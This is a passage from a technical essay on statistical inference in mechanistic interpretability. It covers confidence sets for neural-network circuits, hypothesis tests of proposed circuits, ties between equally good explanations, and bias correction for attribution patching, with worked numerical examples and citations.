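Better scores help to some extent. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradients at all the points between the corrupted and the original input, even if the activation changes much more between some points than others. CEAP, a method by Wu and colleagues, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes there. They compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts each, drawn from about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples more than EAP-IG's, or about as much.

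They also found a cause of instability that better scores can't remove. In GPT-2 small, sentence templates for verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits for single prompts overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit produced by averaging over all the templates therefore depends on how many prompts come from each group, and it may not describe what the network does on any prompt. Researchers who find such groups should estimate a separate circuit for each.

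### An inner and an outer circuit

If a circuit is defined by a cutoff, simultaneous intervals for the effects turn directly into a confidence set. Suppose the target is the set of all connections whose mean effect exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. Each connection's interval allows one of three decisions:

- If the whole interval is beyond the cutoff, the connection belongs to the inner circuit.
- If the interval includes values on both sides of the cutoff, the connection is undecided.
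- If no part of the interval is beyond the cutoff, the connection is out.

The outer circuit consists of the inner circuit and the undecided connections. The confidence set contains every subgraph that includes the whole inner circuit and lies within the outer one. If every interval contains its true value, the true circuit is in this set. With 30 undecided connections, the set has about a billion members, but a list of the inner circuit's connections and a list of the undecided ones describe it completely.

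This set is also a useful check on stability scores. In the example with an overlap of 0.80, Bonferroni intervals for all 32,491 connections extend 0.0048 on each side of the estimates. If effects are equally common throughout that range, about 190 connections are undecided, and only a handful of the true circuit's 100 connections are in the inner circuit. So it can be very uncertain which connections belong even when the overlap is 0.80. Exact patching of a preselected group on new prompts would give narrower intervals, but the set would then describe only that group.

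The construction needs valid intervals for the exact effects, so scores from gradient approximations are not enough. It also assumes that the circuit is defined as the connections with the largest separate effects, which may not form the subgraph that best reproduces the network's behaviour.

*CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each connection appears when the analyst's settings vary, and labels it core, contingent or noise. These frequencies depend on which settings the analyst included, and *CIRCUS* warns that they are not posterior probabilities over all possible ways of pruning.

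Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete random examples from the data set many times and run a search on what remains each time. A component is certified as in or out if the runs agree often enough, and the method abstains on the rest. The certified decisions provably stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

⌊ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p⌋

examples, where τ is the required level of agreement and p the probability of deleting each example. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With τ and p both at 0.9, the guarantee covers four changes.

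Another sample of 1,000 prompts could replace all 1,000 of them, which is far more than four changes, so the certificate doesn't provide coverage of a true circuit. It protects against a few odd examples. On language tasks, the certified circuits also had up to 80% fewer connections than uncertified ones, with the same or better accuracy.

### Testing a single circuit

A confidence set can also come from testing each candidate and keeping those that pass. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests for a circuit that someone has already proposed. Three of them compare the circuit with an ideal:

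- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** without the circuit, the rest of the network's performance on an input should be unrelated to the full network's performance on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a randomly added, presumably useless one.

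The tests covered six circuits from the literature. Two were synthetic circuits in small transformers, which were built by a compiler so that the correct circuit is known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |
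| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Greater-Than circuit did better than the full network on only 7% of inputs, and about half of its connections could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. The same was true of about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit.

The passes are weaker evidence, because all three tests use the ideal as the null hypothesis, which a small sample seldom rejects. Shi and colleagues allowed a circuit's probability of outperforming the network to be anywhere between 40% and 60%. With 40 inputs, a circuit could do worse than the network on 29 of them and still pass at the 5% level. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real discrepancy. A confidence interval for the probability of outperforming the network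 would show directly how strong the evidence from a pass is.

The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that always performs slightly worse than the network fails, while one that performs much better as often as much worse can pass. Strictly speaking, even a perfect copy violates the hypothesis, because it never outperforms the network. The synthetic circuits count as passing because they are constructed to perform identically to the network.

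The other two tests are more flexible and compare the circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits do. To pass when 100 random circuits are sampled, the proposed circuit has to outperform 96. Both GPT-2 circuits outperformed random circuits that contained 90% of the network, so they are not arbitrary collections of connections.

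The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network. But on both GPT-2 tasks, patching the entire network with values from corrupted prompts did less damage than patching only the circuit. This anomaly disappeared when activations were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

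Only the equivalence and independence tests could produce confidence sets over repeated samples of prompts. The sufficiency, partial necessity and minimality tests randomly draw circuits or connections and keep the prompts fixed. A p-value of 0.01 for sufficiency therefore means that the circuit is unusual among subgraphs on these prompts, but doesn't show whether the result would hold on other prompts.

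### Confidence regions for causal graphs

Statisticians who infer causal graphs from data face a similar problem, because there are too many possible graphs to test each one. Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) build easily described sets of graphs in *Interpretable Confidence Regions for Causal Discovery*. The nodes of each graph are measured variables, and an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Observations without interventions generally determine only a class of graphs, so the target is that class. A single graph with some undirected edges can represent it.

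The starting point is the PC algorithm, a widely used method that begins with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes an edge if the two variables appear independent given some set of other variables. A borderline test can lead to a wrong decision, which can affect many later ones. Other researchers introduced a perturbed version that adds random noise to the test statistics and reruns the algorithm many times, so that at least one run is likely to get every decision right.

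Kang and colleagues summarise the resulting collection of graphs in two ways. The first is a confidence ball, which is centred on the ordinary estimate and large enough to include every graph in the collection. The distance between two graphs is the smallest number of basic changes that turns one into the other. The second is a confidence interval, which consists of a lower and an upper graph with every graph in the collection between them. If the interval contains the true graph, every edge of the lower graph is in the true one.

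Their proof handles reruns correctly, unlike the theorem about bootstrap labels. For M runs, the probability that the collection contains the true graph is at least

(1 − (1 − π)ᴹ) × Pr(E).

Here E is the event that no test statistic from the original data has an unusually large error, and π is a lower bound on the chance that one run makes only correct decisions if E occurs. More runs push the first factor towards 1 but don't change Pr(E), because E depends only on the original data.

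The coverage guarantee is asymptotic. It requires variables with a joint normal distribution and assumes that no dependence in the graph is hidden by effects that cancel exactly. If there are weak dependences, a tuning constant must also be larger than their number. That number is unknown, so Kang and colleagues choose the constant by how well the graphs fit the data.

An illustration of the method with ten variables used 20 simulated models and 30 data sets from each. The single estimated graph was often wrong. The older version of the perturbed method had too little coverage in small samples, and turning its collection into a ball improved coverage considerably. A new threshold for the tests then gave much smaller balls with similar coverage.

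Ten variables are very few for a neural network, yet they allow 11,520 different independence tests, one for each pair of variables and each set of other variables to control for. For the 156 attention heads and MLP modules of GPT-2 small, the number of possible tests has 51 digits.

A circuit search doesn't need these tests, because researchers know the network's wiring and can intervene on it directly. The way of reporting results is easier to transfer. A lower and an upper graph correspond to the inner and outer circuits and show which connections are in doubt. A ball is less helpful for a circuit. It could establish that the true circuit differs from the reported one in at most 12 of 32,491 connections, which is precise, without identifying any connection that certainly belongs to the true circuit.

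## When several explanations fit equally well

A shortlist of circuits or labels can stay long for two reasons. The sample may be too small to separate the candidates, in which case more inputs will shorten the list. Or several candidates may have exactly the same error over all possible inputs, and then no amount of data of the same kind will separate them.

An explanation parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this means that exactly one candidate has the lowest risk, or expected error. If several candidates tie for the lowest risk, they form an equivalence class.

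The words "of the given kind" matter because whether an explanation is identifiable depends on what researchers do to the network as well as on the network itself. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

### A network with two sufficient pathways

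An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a small example. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input. The output Y is 1 if at least one node is 1, so the network returns its input.

There are four candidate circuits: the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To run a circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the network's. {A} always gives the right output, because A equals X and the missing B contributes nothing. {B} and {A, B} are also always right, so all three circuits have an error of 0. The empty circuit always returns 0, so its error is p.

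If we prefer smaller circuits, we rule out {A, B}, but {A} and {B} remain tied. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must give {A} and {B} the same score.

Interventions on single nodes do break the tie. If a researcher fixes A at 1, the network returns 1 for every input. The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it predicts that nothing changes, which is wrong whenever X is 0. The errors for all the single-node interventions are:

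| Circuit | No intervention | A fixed at 1 | A fixed at 0 | B fixed at 1 | B fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | p | 1 | p | 1 | p |
| {A} | 0 | 0 | p | 1 − p | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 | p |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} is right in every column, so it is the unique best explanation once the queries include these interventions.

The choice of intervention can matter more than the number of inputs. If p is 0.01, then on one random input, fixing A at 1 refutes {B} with probability 99%, while fixing B at 0 refutes it with probability 1%.

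Many circuit searches score each component by switching it off separately, and they would fail badly here. Setting either A or B to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other node still carries the input. Both nodes therefore score zero, and the search returns the empty circuit, the only one of the four that fails without any intervention. A search can also patch in the other direction, where the input is 0 and one node is set to the value it has when the input is 1. This changes the output whichever node is patched, so the search returns {A, B}. Trained networks show similar compensation, which researchers call the hydra effect.

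*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination and proposes richer queries as the remedy. If some candidate answers every query exactly, adding queries can only shrink the equivalence class. The paper distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, where a flexible class of explanations contains many that predict the recorded data equally well. The main remedy for underspecification is to admit fewer candidates.

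The example is easy because we know which interventions to try. In a large network, two pathways may each compensate for the loss of the other on some prompts but not others, and nobody has a general method for finding the interventions that separate them.

### Ties and rare inputs

Suppose p is 0.01 and a researcher has only 100 random inputs and performs no interventions. The probability that all 100 inputs are 0 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they are, the empty circuit also reproduces every output, so all four candidates fit the data perfectly.

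A confidence set is easy to build here because the full network is one of the candidates. The lowest possible error is therefore zero, and a single mistake excludes a circuit. The set of circuits that make no mistakes in the sample always contains all three members of the equivalence class, so its coverage is 100% at every sample size. The chance that it also contains the empty circuit falls to 5% with 300 inputs and about one in 23,000 with 1,000, while the other three circuits would remain even after ten million inputs.

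The empty circuit is on the list because of sampling error, while the other three tie because of non-identifiability. A bootstrap may not reveal the tie. If a search favors small circuits and breaks ties alphabetically, it returns {A} from practically every sample of 1,000 inputs, and its stability score is close to perfect. With reverse alphabetical order, it would return {B} just as reliably. If it broke ties at random, two runs would agree half the time and share no nodes the other half. Ties can therefore make circuit searches less stable, but a stable result is not evidence that the answer is unique.

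Ties also occur in trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Searching the activations for a proposed algorithm gave no unique answer either. Several algorithms matched the network's causal behaviour, and a single algorithm matched it in different places.

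Language models are too large for a full enumeration, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the group of neurons that a study would report as responsible for an answer, in pre-trained models from three families. More than one subset could be sufficient. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This suggests that, on the same task, a researcher might find a unique group for high-confidence answers and several tied groups for low-confidence ones. The search covered only subsets of the reported group, so it could not find alternatives elsewhere in the network.

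### Covering one member or the whole class

When several explanations fit equally well, "the set contains the right explanation 95% of the time" can mean either that the set contains any given one of them with 95% probability or that it contains all of them at once with 95% probability.

Econometricians faced this choice in partial identification, where even unlimited data would narrow a parameter only to a region, not a point. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) uses the example of the mean of a bounded quantity when some values are missing for unknown reasons. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records of an attribution score between 0 and 1, but 200 of the scores are missing. The other 800 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 (invented figures). If all the missing scores were 0, the overall average would be 0.4, and if they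 were all 1, it would be 0.6. Even with unlimited records, if a fifth of the scores were still missing, the auditor would learn only that the mean lies in an interval 0.2 wide.

If we treat the share of missing scores as known, each end of the region has a standard error of 0.8 × 0.25/√800, or 0.0071. Extending both ends by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.386 to 0.614. In large samples, intervals built this way contain the whole region 95% of the time.

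If the interval only has to cover the true mean, a multiplier of 1.645 is enough, and the interval runs from 0.388 to 0.612. The true mean can be close to at most one end of a region this wide. If it is close to the upper end, an error at the lower end won't exclude it, so the whole 5% can go to errors at the upper end. The same argument applies at the lower end.

An interval that covers the whole region also covers the true value, so it covers the true value at least as often as the region, but it can cover the true value without covering the whole region. Imbens and Manski leave the choice of which to cover to the researcher.

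The shorter interval breaks down when very few scores are missing. The region is then so narrow that an error at either end can exclude the true mean, and coverage can fall to almost 90% at any fixed sample size. The interval would even be shorter than the ordinary one for complete data. As a repair, Imbens and Manski choose the multiplier C that solves

Φ(C + w/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where w is the width of the region, s the standard error of each end, and Φ the normal distribution function. C is 1.96 when the region is a single point and approaches 1.645 as the region widens, and coverage then approaches 95% uniformly. When the width has to be estimated, the result needs more. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that it implicitly requires an unusually precise estimate of the width when the region is narrow. Missing data satisfy that condition,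 because the estimated share of missing scores varies very little when the true share is close to zero. Other problems may not.

Many equivalence classes are not intervals. *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models* (Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer, 2006) covers the general case with a criterion Q that is zero for members of the class and positive for all other candidates. For explanations, Q could be a candidate's risk minus the lowest risk. The confidence region contains every candidate whose sample criterion Qₙ, multiplied by n in the standard case, is at most some cutoff c. It contains the whole class exactly when the largest value of nQₙ among the members is at most c, so for 95% coverage c should be the 95th percentile of that largest value.

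The researcher doesn't know which explanations are best, so the method starts with a provisional set of near-best candidates. It computes the largest criterion value in that set on each of many smaller subsamples, then uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff. This cutoff gives a new set, and the researcher can repeat the step once or twice. The shortlists of near-best circuits described earlier also cover the whole class, but their margin has to allow for errors in every candidate. The subsampling cutoff depends only on candidates close to the best, so it can give a much shorter list, but its guarantee is only asymptotic.

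Even a valid region can miss much of the class in the 5% of samples where it fails. In one example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, a region with a fixed cutoff either contains the whole class or misses half of it, and the probability of missing half doesn't shrink as n grows. A cutoff that increases slowly with n, such as ln n, avoids this but makes the region larger.

Inverting a separate 5% test for each candidate circuit produces a set that includes any given member of the class of equally good circuits 95% of the time. With three tied circuits, however, the set might include all three in only 85% of samples. If it wrongly leaves out {B} but keeps {A} and {A, B}, node A appears in every circuit listed, and a researcher could conclude that the network needs A, although B alone would do. Any claim about what all good explanations have in common therefore requires coverage of the whole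 class. A researcher who believes that one member is the true explanation, and that the others merely fit equally well, needs coverage of that member alone.

### When a valid set has to be unbounded

Even without an exact tie, an identifiable parameter can be so close to one that a finite sample gives almost no information about it. Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* that some standard models allow no confidence interval with both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length. Their main case is regression with measurement error in the explanatory variables.

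Dufour (1997) extended the result in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*. Suppose the parameter is unidentified at some point, and near that point it can take any real value while the distribution of the data hardly changes. A valid 95% set must then be unbounded with a probability of at least 95% at that point and nearly 95% near it. If every distribution in the model allows the same possible samples, the set must sometimes be unbounded even where the parameter is well identified.

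An interval of the form "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" is always bounded, so its lowest coverage over all parameter values is zero, though it can still work well far from the parameter value that causes the problem. Bootstrap intervals are also bounded, so they have the same flaw. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, note that even intervals with good asymptotic coverage in these models have a lowest coverage of zero at every fixed sample size. A researcher also can't solve the problem by using a valid method and reporting only the bounded intervals. Tsao (1998) showed that, under some conditions, the lowest coverage among those intervals is also zero.

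These theorems apply to some explanation parameters and not to others. They don't affect the mean patching effect of a connection, which has exactly one value. Two very different values would also give clearly different data if the scores are bounded. (Unbounded scores can also require infinite intervals, but because of rare extreme values and not because of ties.)

They do apply to ratios such as a circuit's faithfulness. If the denominator, the average effect in the full network, is close to zero, almost any ratio fits the data. Dufour describes a valid method for ratios, which tests each candidate ratio c and keeps those that are not rejected. A candidate is correct if the circuit's effect minus c times the full network's effect averages zero, which an ordinary test can check.

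In an invented example, the average effect is 0.40 in the circuit and 0.50 in the network, each with a standard error of 0.05 and independent errors. The test does not reject ratios from 0.57 to 1.09, which is close to the usual interval of 0.55 to 1.05. If the averages are 0.04 and 0.05 with the same standard errors, the estimated ratio is still 0.8, but the test rejects no ratio at all. The usual interval runs from −1.7 to 3.3, which suggests that the data provide weak information about the ratio when they provide practically none.

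A list of circuits is finite, so no set of them can be unbounded. But Dufour also showed that when the range is bounded, a valid set near a point of non-identification must be practically as wide as the whole range with a probability close to 1 − 2α or more. For a 95% set, 1 − 2α is 90%.

This could happen with circuits. Suppose an auditor has a log of a network's inputs, its outputs and the values of two nodes, A and B. The auditor knows that the network has one of two designs. In the first, A copies the input and B is always 0. In the second, their roles are reversed. If the input is 1 once in 10,000 cases, then 99% of logs with 100 entries contain only zeros, whichever design is real. A valid 95% set must contain the correct explanation at least 95% of the time under each design, which is {A} for the first and {B} for the second. It must therefore nearly always contain both when the log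 is all zeros. The figure is 90% because the two permitted errors of 5% can occur on different logs.

A researcher with access to the network can settle the question by running it once on the input 1. The theorem applies to a given way of collecting data, and people who study neural networks can often collect data differently. But they have to know which rare input to try, and an auditor who has only the log can't try any.

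### Explanations across near-optimal models

The same ideas apply when we use a model to learn about the world, because equally accurate models can have different explanations. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) seek a confidence set for the explanation of the model with the lowest expected loss over the whole population.

Their first method keeps every model whose average loss on the sample is within 2ε of the lowest, where ε bounds all the estimation errors, much as a shortlist keeps near-best circuits. The new step is to compute the explanation of every model kept and report the range. If the best model is in the collection, its explanation is in the range, so the collection's coverage guarantee also holds for the range without further correction. If several models tie for best, the range includes all their explanations.

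The guarantee holds in finite samples, but it has three requirements:

- The class of models must be simple enough for a uniform bound ε to exist.
- It must contain the true relationship between features and outcomes. Otherwise the interval describes the best model in the class and not the process behind the data.
- The researcher must find the most extreme explanations in the collection exactly.

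The last requirement is hard to meet for neural networks. Marx and colleagues train models on a weighted mixture of the loss and the explanation score, try many weights, and keep the most extreme models that still satisfy the loss limit. Any model found this way is in the collection, but if the search misses a more extreme one, the interval is too narrow.

Two other methods use a prior distribution over models. One draws models from the posterior and takes quantiles of their explanations, which gives a credible interval. The other, called conformal, needs no posterior. It draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate new outcomes for the real inputs, fits a second model to those outcomes, and records how far the second model's explanation is from the first's. After 100 simulations, a high quantile of these distances becomes the margin around the explanation from the real data.

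The experiments compared the methods on linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. Each data set had 100 records, and the explanations were Shapley values. The naive method refits the model 100 times and reports the spread of the resulting explanations.

| Method | Coverage (target 95%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive refitting | 51% | 0.25 |
| Near-optimal models | 100% | 3.93 |
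| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive intervals were narrow because every refit had the same error. In an example where only the first feature mattered, the fitted models consistently gave it too little importance. When two features are this similar, the data contain little information about how to divide importance between them, and the fitting method divides it in much the same way each time.

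The range over near-optimal models avoided this mistake but was about four times as wide as the prior-based intervals. Much of that width arises because the bound is general. Ordinary regression intervals for the three coefficients also need no prior and would average about 2.0 in width with this design, but they exist only for simple models.

The coverage of the prior-based intervals depends on the prior. When Marx and colleagues drew the true coefficients from a distribution with a different mean from the prior's, coverage fell to 75% for the Bayesian intervals and rose to 99% for the conformal ones. When the prior's variance was wrong, both stayed above 95%. Conformal coverage was higher in both tests, but that doesn't guarantee the same result for other errors in the prior.

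When two features are identical, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. The first coefficient could then be any number, so a set valid for every possibility has to be unbounded. Suppose the prior gives each coefficient an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the fitted model splits the sum equally. The error in the first coefficient is half the difference between the two, which has a standard deviation of 0.71. Even with unlimited data, the conformal interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.4. The interval reflects the tie because it doesn't shrink to a point, but its finite width comes entirely from the prior. If the true coefficients were 10 and −9, the interval for the first would run from −0.9 to 1.9 and miss the true value. The impossibility theorems don't rule out such an interval because its coverage is guaranteed only on average over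 the prior.

For networks trained on handwritten digits, the conformal intervals for pixel attributions narrowed quickly as the number of training examples grew from 10 to 1,000, and their width was negligible at 10,000. Marx and colleagues suggest that these networks may converge to similar explanations, but they also name the choice of prior as a possible cause, since it is hard to choose a prior for a network's weights. On records of cars' fuel consumption, engine displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance with little uncertainty. On a protein data set, the intervals did not allow a meaningful ranking of the features, possibly because competing models used different ones. Coverage could not be checked on any of the real data because the true explanations are unknown.

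*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* also proposes a set of explanations instead of a single one. Its Rashomon explanation set contains every explanation that is close to the true one and helps a model predict almost as well as possible. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this set is not empty with high probability.

The theorem shows only that the set exists, which is a much weaker result than coverage. The set's definition uses the unknown true explanation, so nobody can compute the set from data and check which explanations belong to it. The paper generates explanations with language models and argues that they recover the set under certain conditions, but the theorem doesn't provide a confidence level for any collection computed from a sample. It also assumes that an explanation far from the truth can't support a near-optimal model. This excludes exact ties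 like the one in the two-pathway network without interventions, where {A} and {B} predict equally well and share no nodes.

The paper motivates its approach with simulated credit scores, computed by a linear formula from four independent features. Five kinds of model predicted the scores with low error but had different Shapley values. For the number of recent credit inquiries, the true importance was 37.5 and the models' values ranged from 35.6 to 41.8. Two models reversed the order of the two least important features. The paper attributes the disagreement to finite data, so this is not an example of an equivalence class. Because the features vary independently, models flexible enough to learn the formula should agree on the values if they have enough data and train well.

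### One true algorithm, or the simplest one

Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, whatever the evidence shows. On this realist view, a tie between explanations reflects ignorance and doesn't justify reporting a whole class of them as the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't dispute that such an algorithm may exist, but argues that finding it requires evidence that singles it out, and that whether the evidence can do so is the question of identifiability.

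The two-pathway network gives some support to the realist view. Its algorithm is "copy the input twice, then return 1 if either copy is 1", and interventions on single nodes lead to {A, B}. The smaller circuits are consistent with this if we read them only as claims about sufficiency. "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true, and a conflict arises only when someone presents A or B alone as the mechanism. Researchers can therefore avoid part of the problem by stating exactly what they claim for a circuit.

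Interventions don't always lead to one answer. Realists often use causal abstraction to define when a network implements an algorithm. Under this definition, changes to the algorithm's variables must have the same effects as matching changes to the network's activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested for this kind of causal alignment and found that several algorithms passed for the same small network. A realist can answer that the criterion is too permissive and needs further conditions, but until someone supplies them, a confidence set has to keep every algorithm that passes.

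Another reply is that researchers could choose the simplest circuit that fits, as scientists routinely do with hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly agrees, and treats simplicity as a restriction on the admissible explanations or as a prior over them, but objects that simplicity often fails to leave a single candidate. Many incompatible circuits can be both faithful and small, and no preference that treats the nodes alike can decide between A and B, because they are symmetric.

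A stronger objection to choosing the smallest faithful circuit is that, in the example, this rule eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that predicts every intervention correctly. If a sample of 100 inputs happens to contain no 1, the rule selects the empty circuit. Simplicity is a sensible guide when the extra parts of a larger explanation do nothing, but redundant parts affect the output when another part fails, and a test that never intervenes on the network can't distinguish redundant parts from parts that do nothing.

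More data doesn't correct a preference for simplicity either. Suppose a Bayesian researcher considers {A} and {B} each four times as probable as {A, B} before seeing any data. All three predict every ordinary output equally well, so the ratio is still four to one after a million inputs. But a single intervention that fixes A at 1 while the input is 0 rules out {B}.

A researcher can still define the parameter as the smallest circuit with the lowest error, and a confidence set for it can be valid. If {A} and {B} tie, the set should contain both. Such a set is evidence about compression, meaning how few parts are enough to reproduce the behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how many parts the network uses.

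We can answer some questions without choosing between the candidate explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) estimates whether two networks have the same interpretation without first identifying it, and demonstrates the method on toy models and pre-trained language models.

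## Errors that more data does not reduce

A confidence interval for a patching effect narrows as researchers add prompts. If the scores are slightly biased, the interval narrows around the wrong value, and more data makes it less likely to contain the true effect.

### A small bias in a large sample

Suppose a connection's true mean effect is 0.50, but a fast approximation of patching gives scores whose long-run average is 0.52. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The usual 95% interval is then off-centre by 0.02 on average, whatever the sample size:

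| Pairs of prompts | Half-width | Bias in standard errors | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.8 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.0155 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 8 | less than one in a billion |

With bias b and standard error s, the coverage is Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s). Bootstrapping the approximate scores gives practically the same interval, because every resample has the same bias. A researcher who knew that the bias was at most 0.02 could make the interval valid by extending it by 0.02 at each end, but its half-width could then never fall below 0.02.

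Real approximations can be much further off. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient-based estimates with exact patching for the five components with the largest exact effects. The average error, as a share of the range of exact effects, was 7% for Gemma-2-2B on the Greater-Than task, 44% for GPT-2 on the same task, and 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect-object task, but the approximation underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

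*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* found errors in the other direction. The approximate scores of connections explained only 27% of the variance in their exact scores, and the regression line had a slope of 0.531. The paper infers from this slope that the approximation makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But if both sets of scores had the same spread, the slope would equal their correlation, which is √0.27, or about 0.52. The weak correlation alone could therefore produce nearly the same slope, and halving every score would not correct the estimates.

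The approximation fails because it extends a straight line from the network's original state, but the output curves as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang trace most of the curvature to the later layers rather than the patched component. Adding a second-order term reduced the error for GPT-2 on Greater-Than from 44% to 34%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 23%. But in one setting, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang also estimated a limit on the error that remains after correction, but in GPT-2 it held for only 82% of the component and prompt combinations they checked, which makes it too unreliable for widening an interval.

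### Correcting the bias with exact scores

A researcher can measure the bias by running exact patching on a small random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method for combining many machine predictions with a few true measurements. For patching, the estimate is

(average approximate score on N pairs) + (average of exact minus approximate score on n other pairs).

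The second average estimates the approximation's bias and corrects for it, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the mean exact effect however inaccurate the approximation is. If the approximate scores have standard deviation sₐ and the differences have standard deviation s_d, the standard error is √(sₐ²/N + s_d²/n).

As an invented example, suppose sₐ is 0.25 and s_d is 0.05, with 10,000 approximate scores and 400 pairs scored both ways. The interval around the combined estimate has a half-width of 0.007. If the exact scores also have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 400 exact scores alone would give a half-width of 0.0245, and matching the combined estimate would take 5,000 exact scores.

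The saving depends on how closely the two scores agree from prompt to prompt. In this example their correlation is 0.98. At a correlation of 0.5, the differences vary as much as the exact scores do, and the correction saves nothing. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the approximate part by a weight λ:

(average exact score on n pairs) + λ × (average approximate score on N pairs − average approximate score on the n pairs).

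Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the approximation. At a correlation of 0.5, the best λ makes the interval about 13% narrower than using exact scores alone. In large samples, estimating λ from the data never gives a worse result than using only the exact scores, but in small samples it can. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the combined estimate is better only if the correlation exceeds a level that depends on n. The coverage guarantee is also asymptotic. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of exact measurements a study needs when the number of predictions is fixed.

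The n pairs must be a random sample. Suppose the approximation is 0.10 too high on the 10% of prompts with the highest approximate scores and correct on the rest. Its mean error is then 0.01. A researcher who runs exact patching only on those high-scoring prompts will subtract 0.10, making the corrected mean 0.09 too low.

Selection bias may have affected an experiment by Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They used a few calibration prompts to estimate the average error in the approximate effects of attention heads in two language models, then corrected the heads' average effects on new prompts. On each calibration prompt, they measured the heads with the largest approximate effects first. The correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% for factual completion. For the indirect-object task in one of the models, it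 raised the error by 52%, which they describe as consistent with selection bias.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the errors of many components on a single prompt share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, they made 256 exact measurements per layer, some on a representative sample of neurons and the rest on those with the largest estimates. Shifting all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in the representative sample lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. This makes the scores more accurate overall, but it doesn't provide an interval for any one neuron, whose error may be far from the median.

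Exact samples can also check for components that the approximation missed. *AtP* (2024) uses the approximation to set aside the components with large effects, then patches random subsets of the rest to bound their effects. This check would suit the two-stage search described earlier, in which researchers use exact patching only on the connections that pass a fast screen.

### Scores that depend on the method

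Researchers make many choices before they compute a confidence interval, and a different reasonable choice can change the result more than a new sample would. Circuit searches are this sensitive to their settings, and so are the scores that people use to judge automatically written labels for sparse autoencoder features.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. A language model wrote a label for each feature from up to ten texts that activate it strongly. Three of the four scores measure how well a language model can use the label:

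- **Simulation:** predicting how active the feature is.
- **Detection:** telling texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.
- **Fuzzing:** judging whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature.

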